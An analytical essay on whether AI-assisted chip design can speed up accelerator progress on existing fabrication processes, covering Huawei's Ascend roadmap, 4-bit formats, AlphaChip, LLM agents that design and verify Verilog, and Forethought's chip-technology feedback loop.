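| Chip | Planned release | 8-bit speed, petaflops | 4-bit speed, petaflops | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
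| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 38.4 |

The gain in the first step, from the 910C to the 950, came from number formats. The 910C does about 0.78 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, going by Xu's figure of 300 petaflops for a system of 384 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists no 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point formats for it. The fastest version of the 950 is slower in 16-bit arithmetic, at about 0.55 petaflops, but it adds those formats. The new architecture also improved the links between chips and made the 950 easier to program, benefits that peak speed doesn't measure.

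From Huawei's 950 to its 960DT, 8-bit and 4-bit speed both double, so the gain can't come from using shorter numbers. It could come from better design, a denser process or more silicon in each package, but outsiders can't yet tell which because the roadmap gives no die areas, process nodes or power figures. The 960PR doubles 4-bit speed again but leaves 8-bit speed unchanged, a design choice like Nvidia's with the B300. Huawei has also shifted its plans for the later 970 toward 4-bit speed. In 2025 it aimed for 4 petaflops in 8-bit and 8 in 4-bit, and it now plans 3.6 and 14.

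Huawei also releases several products from one die. The 950PR and 950DT have the same compute silicon but different memory. The 950PR uses cheaper memory suited to reading a model's input, while the 950DT uses faster memory suited to producing output and to training. Customers get a better chip for each job, but both chips belong to the same generation.

Huawei's systems use more silicon than Nvidia's. Xu said that the Atlas 950, a system of up to 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets, would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's Rubin rack and 56.8 times as many processors. That would make each Huawei processor about an eighth as fast as one of Nvidia's. Nvidia was then counting each die as a processor, so the gap per package is about twice as large.

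Linking thousands of weaker chips can make up for a slower process, but it takes many more wafers, and Huawei admits that it can't make enough chips even for China. In July 2026, Huawei showed an Atlas 950 with 1,024 accelerators, an eighth of the system's maximum. Most of the company's roadmap is still only planned. It will be good evidence for progress on a fixed process only if Huawei delivers the 960 and 970 on time and someone measures how much silicon they contain.

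### How far formats and sparsity can go

Four-bit inference is now common. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, store most of their weights in MXFP4, which takes about 4.25 bits per value including shared scaling factors. Training in 4 bits is harder because small errors build up over many steps. In 2025 Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with most of its matrix arithmetic in NVFP4. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for a version trained in 8 bits. The researchers had to keep some sensitive layers in 16 bits and use special rounding methods, and the model was small by the standards of leading laboratories. Still, the result is good evidence that 4-bit training can work. Nvidia now advertises Rubin's 35 petaflops of 4-bit speed for training as well as inference.

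There is less evidence for using fewer than 4 bits. Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T, also from 2025, limits most weights to −1, 0 or 1 and performs about as well as ordinary models of similar size. But it has only two billion parameters, and its intermediate results still use 8 bits. Such a model saves memory and simplifies multiplication, but it gains little on today's accelerators because their matrix units are built for other formats.

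Rounding errors grow quickly at these lengths, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and a 2-bit number only four. Dally calculates that the worst rounding error is 33% for 4-bit integers, 13% for a 4-bit floating-point format and 9% for a logarithmic one. Logarithmic numbers also make multiplication easier, because it only requires adding the logarithms, but they make addition harder. Shared scaling factors like NVFP4's also reduce the error. They added just 0.8% to energy use on Nvidia's test chip, but they take up memory. If a 2-bit format needed as much scaling data as NVFP4, it would use 2.5 bits per value compared with NVFP4's 4.5, so memory would hold 1.8 times as many values rather than twice as many.

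In his 2024 talk, Dally predicted another tenfold improvement in hardware efficiency from sparsity, number formats and data movement. He gave no date or breakdown, and he works for Nvidia, which sells the hardware. A tenfold gain would sustain the recent 47% annual growth in Nvidia's performance per dollar for about six years. Halving the bits per number again and halving the share of non-zero values again would supply at most a factor of four, and only if models still work with those changes. Better data movement would have to supply the remaining factor of 2.5.

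## Whether AI-assisted design could speed up progress in existing fabs

The argument that AI-assisted design could speed up hardware progress without new fabs has five premises:

1. AI can do most of the work of designing and verifying a chip.
2. That work is what limits the release of better chips.
3. More rounds of design add improvement instead of dividing the same improvement into smaller steps.
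4. Enough improvement is still possible on a fixed process.
5. Existing fabs can switch to new designs without much delay.

If any one of these fails, AI may make chip design much cheaper without making chips improve much faster.

### Google's AlphaChip

Since 2020, Google has used an AI tool called AlphaChip to lay out parts of its TPUs. AlphaChip handles macro placement, the step of physical design that sets the positions of large blocks such as memories. It learns by trial and reward. It places the blocks one at a time on a grid, other software arranges the smaller cells around them, and AlphaChip receives a score that combines wire length, density and congestion. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Google's researchers said AlphaChip produced layouts as good as or better than human ones in under six hours.

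*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, as well as 7 in Axion, its data-centre processor. It also reports that in a blind comparison inside Google in May 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3, and beat another on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. According to the paper, MediaTek announced in 2024 that it had extended AlphaChip to speed up work on its most advanced chips. These are companies' statements about their own work, made partly by AlphaChip's developers, and outsiders can't check them. But Google would have little reason to put worse layouts into a product as valuable as the TPU.

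Outside researchers have not found the same advantage. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) improved on an earlier test by the same researchers that Goldie and colleagues had criticised. In the earlier test, AlphaChip was not pre-trained on other blocks, worked on older 45- and 12-nanometre designs, and had only 26 processes collecting experience, compared with 512 in the *Nature* paper. The new test used Google's pre-trained model, 256 collecting processes and twice the suggested amount of training, and added 7-nanometre designs.

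The main results cover nine cases, three designs on three processes each. Simulated annealing, a much older method that tries random changes and gradually gets stricter about which it keeps, gave shorter wiring than AlphaChip in seven cases. AlphaChip did better on timing in six. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases. A commercial tool from Cadence produced the shortest wiring in eight of the nine cases and used far less computing time. On one large design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, simulated annealing used 900, and Cadence's tool used fewer than 3.

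Igor Markov, a critic of AlphaChip, suggested misconduct. Goldie and colleagues reply that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and co-wrote one of the studies he was reviewing without saying so. *Nature* investigated and in September 2024 published an addendum that Goldie and colleagues say upheld the work.

The newer tests resolve most of the technical objections, but they use three public designs, which may be a poor guide to results on TPU blocks because Google can train AlphaChip for those on its own private layouts. So AlphaChip could work well inside Google and disappoint elsewhere. Google could settle much of this by releasing all its code and data, which Cheng and colleagues say it had not done by November 2025.

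The outcome has little effect on the speed of hardware progress. The human experts in these tests needed less than 12 hours per design, so instant placement would barely shorten a two-year project. Better placement doesn't improve a chip much either. On the three 45-nanometre designs, the worst layout used only 3% to 9% more power than the best.

### Agents that write and check logic

AI could save much more time in logic design and verification. *Agents* based on language models can now do some of both by writing code, running it through chip-design software and revising it.

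*Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025) introduced CVDP, a benchmark of problems in Verilog, a common hardware description language. Models did much worse on its verification tasks than on its code-writing tasks. Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde (2026), in *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation*, tested newer models in March 2026. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, solved 58.6% of the problems that need no tools. On the problems meant for agents, it solved 47.4% without tools and 42.4% with them. When instructed to read every file and write a plan before editing, it solved 47.6% with tools.

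Scores were much higher six months later. In *BEHAVE*, Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) let agents write, test and revise their designs for up to 60 turns. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 95.7% of the tasks in one category of CVDP and 99.4% of those in an older benchmark. The earlier scores aren't directly comparable, because Wu and colleagues used only part of CVDP and changed how it checks solutions. GPT-5.6 Terra also solved 85% of 60 new, harder tasks from fields such as AI, cryptography and compression.

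Wu and colleagues also got around the shortage of public hardware code for training by turning ordinary software into tasks in which a model must write a circuit that behaves the same way. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, went from 55% to 75% on the new tasks after finding and building 100 such exercises for itself.

Verification is still much harder. *DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 95 tasks in which they had to plan and build a complete test environment from a specification. GPT-6 Astra running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, performed best.

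| Requirement | Share of tasks on which it succeeded |
|---|---|
| The test environment compiles | 100% |
| It accepts the correct design | 94.7% |
| Its model of the correct behaviour has no errors | 70.5% |
| It catches all ten planted bugs | 55.8% |
| It covers at least 90% of the design by all four measures | 36.8% |
| All of the above | 21.1% |

On average the agent caught 86% of the planted bugs, but a chip company can't correct a bug in silicon with a software update, so the 14% it missed matter a great deal. Qian and colleagues examined 50 failures from an earlier round and found that 70% came from tests that were too narrow. In one failure, a network filter had to accept a particular 16-bit code. The agent had tried other codes, but none that differed from the correct one only in the last bit, so it missed a faulty circuit that ignored that bit.

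These scores may understate what agents could do in a company. The agent spent only about 16 minutes on each task, could not see the design's code, and got no report of how much of the design its tests covered. Engineers normally have such reports, and a company could let its agents run for days. On the other hand, the largest design had under 23,000 lines of code, whereas a complex processor can have millions. *AgentDV* (2026) describes an agent that can see both the code and its coverage. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent's tests covered an average of 74.5% of the lines.

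The start-up Verkor says it has gone furthest in automating whole chip designs. Its agent turned a 219-word specification into the layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. The processor ran at 1.48 gigahertz in simulation, short of the 1.6 gigahertz that Krishna and colleagues had asked for. They compare the processor's speed to that of an Intel Celeron from 2011. The agent sometimes treated Verilog, which describes circuits that all work at once, as if it were ordinary software that runs step by step.

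*Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an updated agent that spent 80 hours designing VerTQ, a small accelerator for language models. The agent devised the architecture itself, wrote and tested the logic, and fitted the design to an FPGA. Verkor estimates that VerTQ would cover 5.7 square millimetres on a 16-nanometre process, about 1/280 of the area of the B200's compute silicon. Because simulation servers were limited, the agent could test the full model only on inputs of up to 64 tokens. Verkor reports no manufactured chip for either design.

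In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote and verified the processors, but a human still set the goals, approved the work and decided when to stop. Krishna and colleagues call human review the major bottleneck for their newer agent. So far, agents can do much of the logic design for small circuits, but they can't reliably finish verification, which takes about half of a project's time.

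### A 36-month project with faster design

Suppose a new accelerator needs 24 months of design and verification, followed by 12 months of fabrication, packaging and bring-up, the testing of finished chips in boards and racks. Its design time is 36 months. AI shortens only the first part:

design time = 24 months / speed-up + 12 months

| Case | Design and verification | Fabrication, packaging and bring-up | Design time |
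|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 24 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| Half of the design work ten times faster | 13.2 months | 12 months | 25.2 months |
| All of it ten times faster | 2.4 months | 12 months | 14.4 months |
| Instant design | 0 months | 12 months | 12 months |

Making all the design work ten times faster makes the project only 2.5 times as fast, and no speed-up in design alone can make it more than three times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a job that don't get faster limit the overall gain. The second row fits the current evidence best, because agents write logic much more reliably than they verify it.

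AI could indirectly shorten the last 12 months of development by catching bugs before tape-out. Most chips need more than one tape-out, and each additional pass through fabrication and packaging takes four to six months. Once design takes only 2.4 months, a bug that forces a second pass adds more time than the whole design took.

Faster design could also make late changes less disruptive. After the first version of VerTQ was complete, Verkor changed its speed target, and the agent restructured large parts of the design to meet it. If this worked on a full-size accelerator, late requests like the ones that reportedly delayed Microsoft's Maia 200 would cause less delay.

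A shorter design time doesn't automatically shorten the release interval. A company with three staggered 36-month projects can release a chip every 12 months. If design time fell to 14.4 months, by Little's law the company could keep that schedule with an average of 1.2 projects in progress, or keep three in progress and release a chip every 4.8 months.

The effect on the trend rate depends on how much each release improves performance per dollar. The table below starts from Nvidia's recent 47% yearly growth in that measure.

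| Case | Design time | Release interval | Gain per release | Trend rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 36 months | 12 months | 47% | 47% a year |
| Faster design, same schedule | 14.4 months | 12 months | 47% | 47% a year |
| More releases that divide the same progress | 14.4 months | 4.8 months | 17% | 47% a year |
| More releases, each with the full gain | 14.4 months | 4.8 months | 47% | 162% a year |

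The same tenfold speed-up in design could therefore leave the trend rate unchanged or more than triple it. In the second row, the company spends less on engineers, but its customers see no difference.

Customers would also get a one-time gain in any of these cases. A chip that ships 14.4 months after its design starts can use ideas 21.6 months newer than one that takes 36 months. If better ideas accounted for all of the 47% yearly growth, the first chip to benefit would be about twice as good as it would have been otherwise. The real gain would be smaller, because part of the growth comes from new memory and new processes, and a chip's access to these depends more on when it ships than on when its design starts.

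Design work is only one of several limits on releases. Faster chip design wouldn't by itself fix the reported problem with the midplane in Nvidia's Kyber rack, produce more HBM or connect a data centre to the grid.

### What more rounds of design would add

So far, Nvidia's yearly releases seem to have mostly divided the same progress into smaller steps. AI-assisted design could speed up progress because it would increase the amount of design work as well as the number of launches.

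AI-assisted design could speed up progress in existing fabs by letting designers try more options before each tape-out. Verkor's agent built several versions of its processor as full layouts instead of guessing which would be fastest. One version handled branches sooner but needed more logic in its slowest path, and the agent found that the design could still meet its speed target. A human team usually can't take every alternative to full layout.

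The method agents use can also make a large difference to their designs. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, compared two methods on 11 FPGA tasks. Designs by agents that began with a higher-level description and then refined the logic were, on average, 2.6 times as fast as designs by agents that wrote the logic directly. This suggests that agents have a lot of room to improve, but the study compared agents only with other agents, so it doesn't show that they can beat experienced engineers.

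Shorter projects also let engineers learn faster. Lessons from customers' use of one chip could shape a whole new design in little more than a year instead of three. Faster learning could raise the trend rate permanently, whereas using newer ideas in the first chip helps only once.

But new processes and new memory arrive on their makers' schedules, regardless of the number of design rounds. If Nvidia released chips every 4.8 months, several in a row would use the same process and the same kind of HBM. Design would then have to provide almost all of the 47% gain in every release that produces the 162% trend rate.

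Faster design would also use up the remaining improvement sooner, possibly without increasing the total. The further tenfold gain that Dally predicts would take less than two and a half years at 162% a year, instead of about six at 47%.

### How soon fabs can deliver a new design

In an appendix, Forethought writes that it is "often possible to start printing the new chip designs without delay". This is true as far as equipment goes, since a new design on the same process needs new masks but no new machines.

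A chip company may still have to wait, though, because TSMC's customers commit to capacity about six months before manufacturing starts. If design takes only 2.4 months, a company has to reserve wafers more than three months before its engineers begin to avoid a delay. It would probably reserve them for whatever design is ready when manufacturing starts, which is possible on a fixed process, but it would need to be confident that a design will be ready.

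Very short intervals also reduce the benefit of learning from each chip. If a company tapes out a new design every 4.8 months, the next one may go to the fab before the previous one has come back from packaging. Each tape-out also needs its own set of masks, which costs more than $30 million for TSMC's 2-nanometre process, according to Krishna and colleagues. Nvidia could easily afford two or three sets a year, but many smaller companies couldn't.

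The dates Goldie and colleagues give for AlphaChip layouts suggest that the time after tape-out can be much longer than the 12 months in the example.

| Chip | Tape-out with AlphaChip layouts | General availability | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | November 2023 | 39 |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | April 2024 | 31 |
| Trillium | October 2022 | December 2024 | 26 |

Google probably used these chips itself before releasing them generally, and it may have needed further tape-outs, so the figures overstate how long the fab and bring-up took. But if a chip did take 24 months to design and another 26 to reach customers, designing it ten times faster would shorten the project only from 50 months to 28.4.

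*Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected* (Chen, 2026) predicts that many advanced chips will take six to nine months to develop, about a third of today's time. Chen is a senior architect at Tenstorrent, which designs AI accelerators, and offers an informed opinion without data. Chen says that design problems that used to take weeks or even three months to fix now often take days, and that some teams are cutting the turnaround for test chips from months towards days. Much of the remaining time goes on waiting, coordination and handovers between people, which companies can also reduce.

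Krishna and colleagues predict a similar three to six months for the most complex designs, but only up to tape-out. Another 12 months for the fab and bring-up would bring the total to 15 to 18 months. Chen doesn't specify where the six to nine months end. If they end at volume shipment, fabrication and packaging leave at most five months for everything else.

An eight-month project is still conceivable, with two months of design, four of fabrication and packaging, and two of bring-up. The first version of the chip would have to work, and the company would have to reserve wafers in advance and use a package and rack it already uses for other chips. A refresh or a new chiplet could meet these conditions more easily than a new architecture. Chen also expects production constraints to show up sooner as design gets faster, and advises companies to secure manufacturing capacity.

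### Forethought's chip-technology loop

Forethought makes a broader version of the argument. In its chip-technology feedback loop, AI does all the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the lithography machines. This produces better chips without more factories. Those chips run more and smarter AI systems, which do more chip research. Each cycle takes many months.

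Forethought thinks this loop is about 65% likely to sustain accelerating progress by itself, and about 75% likely if AI also improves its own software. It estimates that there is room for about a 100-fold improvement within the current paradigm, and about a million-fold in total if chips approached Landauer's limit, a physical minimum for the energy that ordinary computing needs. Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and they don't account for human obstacles such as regulation.

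The 65% depends on how much research it takes to improve chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, measure this with a number called r:

chip technology = constant × (all research so far)^r

If r is 1, doubling the total research ever done doubles the quality of chips. If AI does the research, better chips also mean more research each year. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, because each doubling of total research more than doubles the amount AI can do per year. If r is below 1, progress slows after an initial boost.

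They reach their estimate of r in four steps.

| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Past returns to all inputs into hardware research | About 5 |
| Counting only human thinking, assumed to be 60% of the inputs | About 3 |
| Adding the greater capability of models trained on better chips | About 6 |
| Allowing for the easiest improvements having gone first | About 4 |

They lower the estimate further, without giving a number, because some experts think chips are approaching fundamental limits, but they still expect r to be comfortably above 1.

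Some of these steps are better supported than others. The increase from 3 to 6 follows from assuming that doubling the computing power used to train a model also doubles the useful work it does per operation. The reduction to 4 is a judgement. Davidson and colleagues describe the piece as a rough research note in which they have limited confidence.

The formula also includes no delay. With r at 4, each doubling of research would make research grow eight times as fast, which is impossible if new chips take a year to arrive. Even after a better chip ships, most of the AI systems doing the research would run on older chips for a while. Forethought allows for such delays and expects them to make this loop start less suddenly than the software loop.

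### Returns to research on a fixed process

A more serious objection is that the starting value of 5 measures the returns to all hardware research, while a company on a fixed process can improve only its chip designs. Davidson and colleagues say the value covers improvements in computing power per dollar, including those from better energy efficiency and cheaper manufacturing. Much of that improvement came from new process nodes, so the value could greatly overstate what chip designers can achieve without them.

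Earlier attempts to separate design from manufacturing allow a rough correction. If spending on design research grew as fast as spending on all hardware research,

r on a fixed process = r for all hardware research × design's share of the gain

with the share measured on a logarithmic scale. Starting from an r of 4, design has to account for more than a quarter of the gain for r to stay above 1.

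| Past progress | Design's share of the gain | r on a fixed process |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's AI chips, K20X to H100 | At most 65% | At most 2.6 |
| Graphics chips running games, 2011–2017 | At most 26% | At most about 1 |
| Bitcoin-mining chips | About 9% | About 0.3 |

The first row uses the corrected version of Dally's figures, and the other two use the results of Fuchs and Wentzlaff. AI chips have easily passed the test so far, but largely through gains that engineers can't keep repeating. As those gains run out, AI chips may become more like the mature products in the other two rows. The objection considerably weakens the case for accelerating progress on a fixed process but doesn't refute it.

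The best reply is that Forethought's loop includes research at TSMC and ASML, so it never assumed a fixed process. A company can often introduce a new process in an existing building, as TSMC is doing with some of its 5-nanometre equipment. Forethought expects AI to automate the quickest parts of the loop first, and the resulting progress to shorten delays in the slower parts. Chip design would then only have to keep progress going until AI-assisted research on manufacturing began to produce improvements. This reply is reasonable, but it means giving up the fifth premise, since refitting a fab takes longer than changing its masks.

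Chips could also improve faster for some years even if r were below 1. With an r of 0.3, increasing the total design research ever done a thousandfold would still make chips about eight times better. AI might provide that much research if it became cheap enough, though testing its ideas in silicon would still mean waiting for the fab.

The remaining room for improvement then limits progress. Dally's tenfold gain is only 3.3 doublings, and Forethought's hundredfold gain, which includes manufacturing research, is 6.6. If each AI-assisted design project took 14.4 months, doubled performance per dollar, and began only after the previous chip had shipped, a tenfold gain would take about four years. Further progress would then depend on new manufacturing processes.
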